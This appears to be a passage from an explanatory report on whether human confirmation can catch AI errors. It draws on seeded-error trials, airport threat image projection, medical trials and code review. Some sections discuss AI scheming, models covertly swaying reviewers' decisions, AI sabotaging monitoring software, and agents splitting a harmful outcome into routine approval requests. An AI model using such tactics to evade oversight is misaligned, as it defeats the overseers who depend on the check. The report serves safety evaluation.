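The owner can collect the network's own errors by measuring the true level with a dipstick on a random sample of transfers, whether or not anyone doubted the reading, and keeping the cases where the network was wrong. This is fairer than using the log of readings that operators rejected, which contains only errors that people caught. At an error rate of 1 per cent, finding 30 errors would take about 3,000 measured transfers, or 15 years on a tank with 200 transfers a year. The owner would therefore have to pool errors with other sites that use the same network, or run the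 network on archived pictures whose true levels are known.

### How many errors a trial needs

If operators miss a share m of errors, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance that they catch n errors in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. With m at 0.1, they would catch 29 in a row less than 5 per cent of the time, because 0.9²⁹ is 0.047. A trial with 29 errors and no misses therefore supports a miss rate below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. The general formula is:

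n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m), or roughly 3 / m

A miss rate below 0.01 needs 299 errors without a miss. If operators miss one or two, the same claim needs a larger trial:

| Risk reduction factor claimed | Errors needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Before the trial starts, the owner has to choose its size and the number of misses allowed. A crew with a true miss rate of exactly 0.1 will catch all 29 errors about once in 21 attempts, so an owner who repeats a failed trial often enough will eventually get a pass.

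Good operators can also fail the trial. Operators with a true miss rate of 0.05, half the maximum for a factor of 10, have only a 23 per cent chance of catching all 29 errors. A trial of 61 errors with two misses allowed raises their chance of passing to 41 per cent.

Seeding errors into one transfer in ten gives the tank owner 20 trials a year. At that rate, gathering evidence for a factor of 10 takes about a year and a half, and gathering it for a factor of 100 takes 15 years. Claiming a factor of 100 is therefore realistic only with a simulator or many similar sites.

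### Differences between people, and people who know about the test

The formula assumes that trials are independent and all have the same miss rate, but 29 trials with one operator are evidence about that operator only. Suppose one operator in five clicks "confirm" without looking and the other four catch everything. The crew then misses 20 per cent of errors, so the check reduces errors by a factor of 5. If the owner ran all 29 trials on one operator chosen at random, the chance of a perfect score would be four in five.

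Spreading the trials evenly across the crew solves only part of the problem, because the result then applies to the crew's average, which can hide a weak operator. If four operators each miss 2 per cent of errors and the fifth misses 40 per cent, the average is 9.6 per cent and the crew just qualifies for a factor of 10, but the factor is 2.5 whenever the fifth operator is on duty. To support a factor of 10 for each of the five, the owner would need 29 trials per person, or 145 in all.

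Awareness of the test is harder to correct for. People who know a trial is under way look more carefully, so their miss rate is probably lower than on an ordinary night. The owner can tell operators that tests happen without telling them when, but small cues can still give a test away, such as a supervisor who always visits the control room first or a test picture slightly sharper than the live feed.

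### Threat image projection at airports

Airport security has used a similar method for more than 20 years. Threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image; otherwise, colleagues search the bag. The system records each planted threat as found or missed. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

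Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. The system put a threat into 2.9 per cent of images. The researchers asked how many planted images a screener must see before the score separates good screeners from weak ones. To answer this, they measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance.

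A reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups, required about 100 images per screener in the early years. A reliability of 0.8, the recommended minimum when a low score has consequences for the individual, required 214 on average. By the last half-year it required 324, and 82 per cent of screeners had seen fewer. Average hit rates had risen to around 90 per cent, which left little difference between screeners to measure. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the images, since each type of machine drew on a library of about 1,000 images and the airport replaced as little as 10 per cent of it a year. Tank operators who see the same 30 foam pictures every year could also come to recognise them.

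The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50 per cent higher odds of finding the item, so the scores do reflect a real skill. But screeners found only 79 per cent of these items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. A projection score of 90 per cent would imply a risk reduction factor of 10, whereas 79 per cent gives 4.8. The gap would vary with how well the testers hid the items.

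One likely reason is that some planted images are too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. They judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws may score well without getting better at finding weapons.

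The system also does not measure false alarms for individual screeners, so someone who stopped every bag would score 100 per cent. The screeners knew that the system was monitoring them. Buser and colleagues also warn that once the system reports that it planted nothing, a screener may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

The most important limit for a check on AI is that these screeners had no AI advice. The machines in the study did not detect explosives automatically, so the hit rate reflects how often unaided screeners miss rare threats. To measure the conditional miss rate, an airport would have to plant threats that its detection software had failed to flag. Threat image projection is good evidence that an organisation can seed rare events into routine work for years, but its scores do not transfer to people who check a machine's answer.

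### Records that look like evidence

Records of what operators accept and reject are poor evidence that the human check works, although most organisations already have them and they are much cheaper than a trial. If the tank network is wrong on 1 per cent of readings, an operator who catches every error agrees with it 99 per cent of the time, only one percentage point less than an operator who accepts every reading without looking.

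Override rates have the same weakness, because an operator can reject 1 per cent of readings without rejecting the wrong ones. A rate of zero is more informative. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing its work, but this argument needs a reasonable number of cases. A tank operator who handles 40 transfers a year has a 67 per cent chance of meeting no errors, so a year without overrides does not show that the operator has failed to review the readings.

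A recorded approval shows who released an output, not that the output was correct. Review times can expose a bad check, since an operator who clicks "confirm" after two seconds has not read the float gauge. But they can't confirm that a check was done well, because an operator who takes a minute may have been on the telephone.

A clean accident record is weak evidence that the human check works if other barriers are also preventing accidents. With two dangerous network errors a year and a trip that fails 5 times in 1,000, the tank would overflow only about once a century even if the operators caught none of the errors.

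### The argument in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The claim about the human check might be that operators stop at least nine in ten of the dangerous errors that version 3 of the network makes on this tank, at up to 200 transfers a year. That claim holds only if five narrower claims all hold. A defeater is a doubt that would undermine a claim if it proved true.

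| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Changes that void the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators can detect the error | Seeded trial with the network's own errors, covering every operator | The test errors came from the log of readings that operators had rejected | New model version, camera or lighting; new staff |
| They can act in time | Time from the wrong reading to a closed valve, measured on busy shifts | The clock stopped when the operator voiced a doubt | Faster pump; more tanks per operator |
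| They have the authority | Written permission to stop the pump, and records of operators using it | Managers penalise needless stops | New contract, bonus scheme or management |
| They judge independently enough | Miss rates on the network's own errors and on planted ones; a gauge with its own sensor | The control system blends the gauge and network readings | New display; a shared sensor |
| They will still be able to next year | Repeated trials, unaided practice and staffing records | The catch rate falls between trials | Staff turnover; cancelled practice |

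The owner should measure detection and timing in the same trial. Multiplying results from separate trials is valid only if hard errors take no longer to deal with than easy ones.

The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Tan distinguishes mathematical proof, data, recorded decisions by people with the right authority, and engineering assumptions backed by review or testing. A signed rule can show that operators are allowed to stop the pump, but data are needed to show whether they do so when a delivery is late. Bridges and colleagues rank the sources for a failure rate, from weakest to strongest, as expert judgement, generic data, predicted values and data from the site itself. For a check on AI, site data are hard to replace because no handbook covers this network's errors.

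For the human check to be independent, the operators' errors must not overlap too much with the network's, and their response must meet the criteria for an independent protection layer, so that the fault behind the hazard cannot disable it. A good trial score does not show that the response meets those criteria. For example, the float gauge may have worked throughout the trial, but if it shares a power supply with the camera, one fault could disable both.

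The claim about next year is a forecast, so the safety case needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would end it early. The clearest example is a new model version. Suppose version 4 reads foam correctly but mistakes wet streaks for the surface. The operators' record of catching 29 foam errors doesn't show that they would catch this new error. Ghanem recommends remeasuring the coincident-failure ratio after every change of model, vendor or fine-tuning.

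The evidence also becomes invalid if the tank has more than 200 transfers a year. The claim doesn't cover that volume, and more errors would get past the operators even at the same miss rate.

New staff weaken the safety case in proportion to the share of the work they do. If two of the five operators leave and their untested replacements handle 40 per cent of transfers, the old trial cannot rule out that the crew now misses 40 per cent of errors, even if the remaining three operators catch everything. Bridges and colleagues want every shift trained for a credited response, including the stand-ins who cover illness and holidays. The trials should include the same people.

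Tan's framework has a useful rule for the period after such a change. If the evidence for any required condition has lapsed, the record's status becomes "not ready" and the work returns to the existing process without AI. On the tank, operators would measure levels by dipstick until the new trial was complete. The network could still run in the background, which would help the owner collect its errors.

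### A published safety case that relies on oversight

Safety cases for advanced AI models also use human oversight as a premise. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the argument, ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human employees from doing severe damage. To cause severe harm under similar oversight, a model would therefore need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not.

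*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a counter-case to the premise about oversight. It argues that if reviewers let harmful changes through even when nobody hides them, a model with little skill at concealment could still cause severe harm.

Their most basic objection is that DeepMind describes "default oversight" only in the abstract. The safety case does not define who reviews the model's work, who can approve or stop it, how quickly they must respond, or how they would shut the model down. Without these details, nobody could design a seeded-error trial for the check. In the tank example, this would be like claiming credit for an operator without specifying the valve or the time available.

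The reviewers also dispute that ordinary oversight works as well as the argument requires. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software deployment sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both were accidents rather than sabotage, and neither involved skilled concealment. A few famous failures do not give a failure rate, but they refute a claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm.

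Even if oversight of employees were reliable, AI might be harder to oversee. The counter-case is that AI can act faster and produce more output than people can review, and that many copies of a model can make the same mistake. Reviewers also suffer from automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure. According to Barrett and colleagues, models in one of DeepMind's tests swayed people's decisions undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time. Those people would have a risk reduction factor of only about 1.8 to 2.9 as a barrier against that kind of manipulation. However, a laboratory task may not resemble oversight inside a company.

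DeepMind had raised several of these doubts in its own safety case. It acknowledged that a model might have coding or cybersecurity skills its reviewers don't understand, act too quickly for them, or have more opportunities to cause harm than an employee does. Oversight of AI may also be weaker than oversight of people, especially when reviewers face large volumes of AI-written code, and economic pressure may discourage the company from strengthening it. DeepMind considered these doubts important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

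The reviewers do not argue in the counter-case that severe harm will occur. They had limited contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be too strict for a research paper. Their objection seems right for a deployment decision, because a developer that lists the ways its human check could fail must also show how often those failures happen.

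Barrett and colleagues suggest limiting the claim to a specific environment with named oversight mechanisms, and not applying the safety case where those mechanisms are missing. They also ask for operational evidence of how reviewers and monitoring systems perform in realistic adversarial conditions, and for evidence that the layers of oversight are independent. That independence could be lost if AI systems help write the monitoring and logging software that later oversees AI, because a fault or deliberate sabotage in that software could disable the oversight when reviewers need it.

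## Whether human confirmation can be a barrier for general-purpose AI

The tank network produces one kind of answer, which a person can check with a dipstick. The people in DeepMind's safety case have a harder job because they oversee a general-purpose model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Large language models, which write text or code in response to a request, are the most familiar kind. They presumably belong in TR 5469's Class III, so a careful owner would keep them advisory and have a person confirm what they produce.

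Suppose the tank's owner asks a language model to plan each transfer. The model writes a two-page plan covering which tank to fill, what order to open the valves in, how fast to pump and what to do if an alarm sounds. An operator reads and approves it. Later the owner lets the model carry out its own plans as an agent, which is a system that takes a chain of actions. The operator now approves the actions instead of the plan.

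### Why open-ended outputs are harder to check

No single measurement shows whether the plan is right. Several plans could be safe, and Tan notes that competent experts may legitimately disagree about whether an output meets some engineering requirements. Experts can write down what counts as correct for a set of cases, but this takes a lot of work and won't cover the next patient. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did it in *First, do NOHARM* for 100 real requests for specialist medical advice, with a panel of 29 doctors making 12,747 ratings of 4,249 actions that a doctor might take.

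An error in a plan is also harder to find than a wrong number. It may be half a sentence that puts valve B before valve A, among 30 correct steps, and it reads as smoothly as the rest. Fluent text might also make people more trusting, but *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as a plausible concern that the studies it identified had not tested directly. The effort of checking is a simpler explanation and has some support. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more often when its output is harder to verify.

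A high volume of output makes this worse. Suppose a reviewer has time to read 30 per cent of a model's output carefully and approves the rest unread. If they miss 20 per cent of the errors in what they read, 76 per cent of all errors get through, which gives a risk reduction factor of 1.3. Catching every error in what they read would raise it only to 1.4. Hiring more reviewers helps if every stage of the review grows. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose by about 60 per cent in a year. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh up the reviews, rose by only 32 per cent, so the average number of submissions per chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

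People also use these models for work they could not do themselves. An operator who asks for a program to control the pump may be unable to read code, in which case they would miss close to 100 per cent of its errors even without automation bias. They also cannot safely assume that the errors will be in the difficult parts. Bengio and colleagues describe the models' abilities as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in an image.

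An overloaded or underqualified reviewer may well ask a second AI to check the plan. Ghanem cites research in which models acting as judges favoured their own text, and in which different models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Using another company's model only partly solves this, because companies train on much of the same public text. An operator who pastes the plan into another chatbot and follows its answer has contributed no judgement. Any credit for reducing risk then belongs to the second model, and somebody would have to measure how often it misses the first model's errors.

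### Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice

Medicine has the best experiments on whether people catch a language model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

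Blinded assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning at 84.9 per cent with the unchanged advice and 73.3 per cent with the flawed advice. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with the unchanged advice and 76.1 per cent with the flawed advice.

Those averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, since half the cases in the second group had no inserted error. If that group did as well as the first on the unaltered cases, it was right in about 62 per cent of the flawed ones, which implies a risk reduction factor of about 2.6. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others did as well as the first group, those who read the wrong advice were right about half the time, which implies a factor of about 2. These are rough estimates, but neither is near 10, and the physicians had recently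 been taught to look for errors.

A later trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. The 72 physicians, all with AI training, worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1. Everyone received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal with a numerical rating of the recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

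The remedy probably looks more effective in this trial than it would be in a hospital. The ratings were averages from three other language models, and the researchers introduced the errors. Those three models are more likely to share errors that ChatGPT makes itself, and the light would then be green for a wrong answer.

The third trial used a model's own mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. A GPT-4o-based assistant ran in every consultation, and each was randomly assigned to show or hide its suggestions. The hidden suggestions gave a baseline for how often doctors made the same mistakes on their own. When the assistant was wrong, doctors agreed with it in 38.8 per cent of cases where its suggestion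 was hidden and 55.8 per cent where it was shown.

The gap between the two figures could be due to chance, and one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker. The 38.8 per cent is more informative, because it can only arise if the same cases misled both the doctors and the model. The researchers chose difficult cases, so the figure would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic. The assistant helped overall, with doctors including the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with it and 62.3 per cent without it.

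### A model's own errors and its citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to separate errors caused by the model's advice from errors on questions that are hard for both physicians and the model. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the choice of a language model that searches medical literature and cites its sources. They judged whether each source supported the model's answer, then kept or changed their own. Everyone did both steps in the same order, so this was not a randomised trial.

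Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. From the published counts, the model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions:

| Decisions | Physicians wrong | Implied risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| All 736, before seeing the model's answer | 29% | 3.4 |
| The 92 where the model was wrong, before seeing its answer | 48% | 2.1 |
| The same 92, after seeing its answer | 66% | 1.5 |

This is the same pattern as in the earlier illustration with 1,000 camera pictures, where the miss rate rose from 10 to 30 and then 60 per cent. A hospital that assumed the physicians would catch the model's errors as often as they decide correctly unaided would overstate the protection by a factor of more than two. The model alone was right in 87.5 per cent of the decisions, slightly more often than the physicians who could overrule it.

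When physicians had the right answer and the model had a wrong one, they gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the model, but in only 2 of 25 if they thought none did. The numbers are small, and physicians who were already wavering may have been more inclined to see support in a source. Still, people are supposed to use sources to check a language model, and here sources helped them reject unsupported answers but did little against wrong answers that came with a plausible reference.

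### What the model leaves out, and what people ignore

All these studies concern wrong statements, but a language model's most serious errors in medical advice are usually omissions. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools on their consultation cases. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, and omissions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, so even the worst system was better than no care. Confirming each recommendation in turn would not show a doctor what the system had left out, such as a necessary blood test.

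In a randomised part of the same study, 101 American generalist physicians wrote management plans with and without AI. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those with conventional resources, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good suggestions the model had made. When they used it, they exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it, which suggests they did little to question its answers.

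A low acceptance rate is no more reassuring than a high one, because busy clinicians also reject good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which experts reviewed 1,000 urgent alerts from a language model and judged 92 per cent of the advice mostly or definitely safe. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5 per cent of cases and partly in 57.3 per cent. The experts considered 72 per cent of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

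### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

Software companies already have a human check on most changes. When a developer proposes a change, a colleague must read and approve it before it is merged into the product. AI lets developers propose far more changes, but their colleagues read no faster than before.

Code written by general-purpose AI has needed checking. Ghanem cites a test in which about 40 per cent of the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks had exploitable flaws. He also cites an analysis of some 331,000 C programs from nine models, which found that at least 62 per cent were vulnerable. Newer models may do better. In another experiment that Ghanem cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one. Those with the assistant were also the first to review their own code, and they were more likely to believe it was secure.

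Companies can easily measure how many changes they merge and how many they later revert, meaning undo. If output triples and the revert rate stays flat, a manager might conclude that review is keeping up. The following invented figures show why that doesn't follow:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Faulty changes | 100 | 300 |
| Faulty changes that reviewers stop | 80 | 150 |
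| Faulty changes merged | 20 | 150 |
| Faulty changes later found and reverted | 10 | 30 |
| Share of merged changes reverted | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Faulty changes still in the product | 10 | 120 |

The reviewers' risk reduction factor has fallen from 5 to 2, and there are 12 times as many undiscovered faults. The revert rate is the same because developers now find only a fifth of the merged faults instead of half. This drop is plausible because the people who would look for the faults are busy reviewing.

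A flat revert rate could also hide an improvement in the AI's code if reviewers catch a smaller share of the faults. Developers may also fix a fault with a new change, which isn't counted as a revert. To test whether review works, a company could plant faulty changes or have someone thoroughly examine a random sample of merged changes.

### Approving an agent's actions

Agents that write code or operate software usually ask the user for permission before certain actions, such as running a command or deleting a file. These requests are a human check in the confirmation arrangement, but the user sees them one at a time, and the harm may come from the actions combined. For example, an agent operating the tank might ask to mute an alarm for maintenance, then to open valve 4, then to start pump 2. Each request looks routine, but approving all three fills the tank with its alarm off.

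Approval rates are ambiguous here too, as in the tank example. A user who approves a larger share of requests in their sixth month than in their first week may have learned which requests are safe, or may have stopped reading them. Many tools also let users approve a whole type of action in advance. For those actions, the check clearly doesn't reduce risk, so its risk reduction factor is 1.

A human check may work better if the agent asks for approval less often. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 tasks of 100 steps each, and ten of the tasks contain one harmful, irreversible step. A user who must approve every step sees one harmful request in 10,000 and, with ten minutes per task, has six seconds for each request. If the agent asks only about irreversible steps, and each task has two, the user sees one harmful request in 200 and has five minutes for each. Both changes should reduce the miss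 rate, because rarity and time pressure strongly affect how often people miss harmful requests.

Limiting human confirmation to irreversible steps works only if something other than the agent decides which steps are irreversible. A fixed list can include deleting records, sending messages outside the company, paying money and opening certain valves. But nobody reviews a harmful step that is missing from the list, or a harmful series of reversible steps. The owner therefore needs other protection for unreviewed steps, such as backups and limits on what the agent can reach.

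### Persuasive justifications

Unlike a level sensor, a language model can also generate arguments for its output. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content.

A reviewer should therefore not treat being convinced as evidence that an output is right. If AI can argue well for either side of a question, a good argument for a plan gives the reviewer little reason to trust the plan. This applies especially to reviewers who have only the AI's explanation to go on.

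The result does not give a miss rate for reviewers. Changing an opinion is different from confirming a fact that can be looked up, and an operator with a float gauge can check it and ignore the model's argument. A model's explanation of a diagnosis is also not necessarily meant to persuade.

A little direct evidence comes from medicine. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they saw a biased response from a model. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The confidence intervals are extremely wide, so we can't tell from this study how large the effect is. Its direction is consistent with the earlier experiments on explanations and with Chanda and colleagues' study, in which some sources misled physicians. The easiest precaution is to show reviewers the evidence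 first and the model's argument only after they have recorded a view.

### When AI drafts the hazard analysis

Safety engineers also use language models, sometimes to draft the list of hazards on which the whole safety argument depends. A hazard missing from that list gets no safety function or barrier. A reviewer who misses the omission may not find out until an accident years later.

Siddique calls the narrowing effect of an AI-drafted list the competence shadow. It has four parts: the draft narrows engineers' thinking, checking it takes up their time, they doubt hazards that the AI did not mention, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes shorten the schedule.

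The model assigns each part a number. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of hazards and the AI finds 65 per cent. The draft leaves the engineer able to think of 80 per cent of possible failures, with 30 per cent of their effort free to look for new ones. They keep 70 per cent of the findings that the AI didn't share, and they have 60 per cent of the usual time. These multiply:

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.086

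The engineer therefore finds only 8.6 per cent of the hazards that the AI missed, a risk reduction factor of 1.1, compared with 6.7 for an engineer who works alone. Siddique compares four ways of working:

| Way of working | Share of hazards found in the model |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% |
| AI drafts, one engineer reviews | 68% |
| Engineer analyses, AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
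| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineer drafts, AI looks for gaps | 90% |

All these results depend on assumed inputs, which Siddique describes as illustrative and not measured in safety engineering. Some of the calculations also need correcting. According to the paper, an AI must find 74 per cent of hazards before reviewing its draft is as good as working alone, but the paper's own formula gives 84 per cent. With one engineer instead of three, the formula for separate work gives 84 per cent. This is less than the engineer finds alone, which is impossible because the combined list includes everything the engineer found. The drafting-first result of 90 per cent assumes that managers don't shorten the schedule. If they cut the time by 15 per cent, as Siddique assumes for separate work, the result falls to 81 per cent.

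The available data concern the quality of the AI's drafts. Siddique cites one study in which 64 per cent of a language model's responses contained useful information for hazard analysis. In another, only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios from four models were valid, and in a third, about half of ChatGPT-4's proposed unsafe control actions needed correction. A field experiment with 758 consultants is closer to the question of whether human confirmation can be a barrier, although the consultants were not looking for hazards. On a task beyond the AI's abilities, those who used it did 19 percentage points worse than those who did not.

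It is credible that engineers who see an AI draft first will miss more of the hazards it omits, since Skitka's students missed many more events when their aid did not flag them. The size of the effect is unknown, but measuring it would be fairly simple. Researchers could give engineers the same design, show half of them an AI draft first, and count how many of the hazards missing from the draft each group finds. Until that is done, a safety team loses little by having engineers write their own list of hazards first, provided they are given the time to do it.

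### The case for human confirmation

Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. A large puzzle may take a person an hour to solve and a minute to check. Similarly, doctors can check a transcript of a consultation against what they heard in the room. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. This reduction, by a factor of about 8, is far better than any result in the diagnosis trials. The review adds that omissions can be particularly hard to spot.

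Specialists can also catch many errors in their own field. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of a model's responses. They often described these as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. A cardiologist overseeing the model usually identified the fabrications, and the two together made fewer errors overall. Usually catching them means catching more than half, which reduces the number that get through by a factor of more than 2, but this is no basis for claiming a factor of 10.

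Machines can take over part of the checking, provided they follow fixed rules and do not learn from the same data as the model. Tan describes solvers that report when a problem has no solution and supply a certificate that a separate, much simpler program can verify. In Tan's wing demonstration, a language model wrote the program that defined the part's shape. The program had to pass 23 fixed checks before engineers used it. It passed them all on the first attempt, so nobody had to read the code to know that the shape met those conditions.

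Ghanem's example is a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which AI systems had to find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68 per cent of those. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. This task suits automation because running the program shows whether an attack works and whether the repair stops it.

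Ghanem concludes that people should keep three jobs that such checks cannot do: deciding what the system is required to do, taking responsibility for the result, and stopping everything if the checks may have failed. Deciding the requirements is still difficult, because the wing program could pass all 23 checks and violate a requirement that the engineers forgot. But engineers can write the list once, without time pressure, and have others review it, so they have a better chance of getting it right than someone who has to read a new program every hour.

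### Sorting tasks by checkability, reversibility and volume

Ghanem lists five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to give an AI: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and exposure to attack. For a human check, the most useful questions are whether the person can tell that an output is wrong, whether anyone can undo it, and how many outputs the person has to check.

Checkability has the most direct effect on the miss rate. It depends on the task, the person and the available evidence. For example, a cardiologist can check a heart report that a tank operator can't.

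Reversibility gives somebody else a chance to correct the faults a reviewer misses, though it doesn't help the reviewer notice them. If a reviewer misses half of the faulty changes to a program, and later monitoring finds and undoes 80 per cent of those before they do harm, only one fault in ten causes harm. The reviewer reduces the number of harmful faults by a factor of 2 and the monitoring by a factor of 5, which gives a combined factor of 10. The factor for monitoring needs its own evidence, and some things that look reversible are not. A company can restore an old version of its software, but it can't recall customer data that the faulty version sent out.

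The volume of outputs limits both, because it determines how long a person can spend on each one. An owner can also change the volume more easily than the other two.

The credits in the last column are judgements based on the evidence above. Each would need a trial on the actual task with the model's own errors.

| Task for the human check | Can the person tell? | Can anyone undo it? | Volume | Credit that an owner could try to defend |
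|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor corrects notes of a consultation they attended | Usually, except for omissions | Yes, until someone acts on the note | Moderate | 5 to 10 for wrong statements, less for omissions |
| User approves a few irreversible agent actions, with independent evidence for each | Yes, if the evidence covers the likely errors | No | Low | Up to 10 |
| Specialist confirms a diagnosis or treatment | Partly | Often not | Moderate | About 1.5 to 2.5 |
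| Developer reads AI-written code that has also passed fixed tests | Partly | Often | High | Credit for the tests; little for the reading |
| Engineer reviews an AI-drafted hazard list | Poorly, because the danger is what is missing | Not after an accident | Low | None, unless the engineer writes a list first |
| User approves every step an agent takes | Rarely, in the time available | Varies | Very high | None |
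| Person approves work beyond their own skill | No | Varies | Any | None |

The tank transfer plan could belong in several rows. Reading two pages of fluent instructions and clicking "approve" is close to confirming a diagnosis, so the owner should expect a factor of about 2. If the owner turns the plan into a form with separate boxes for the tank, the valve order and the pumping rate, a simple program can check each entry against the site's rules. The operator can then concentrate on the one irreversible step, starting the pump, and read the float gauge before allowing it. This arrangement might justify a factor of 10, though a printed checklist could then do nearly the same job as the language model.
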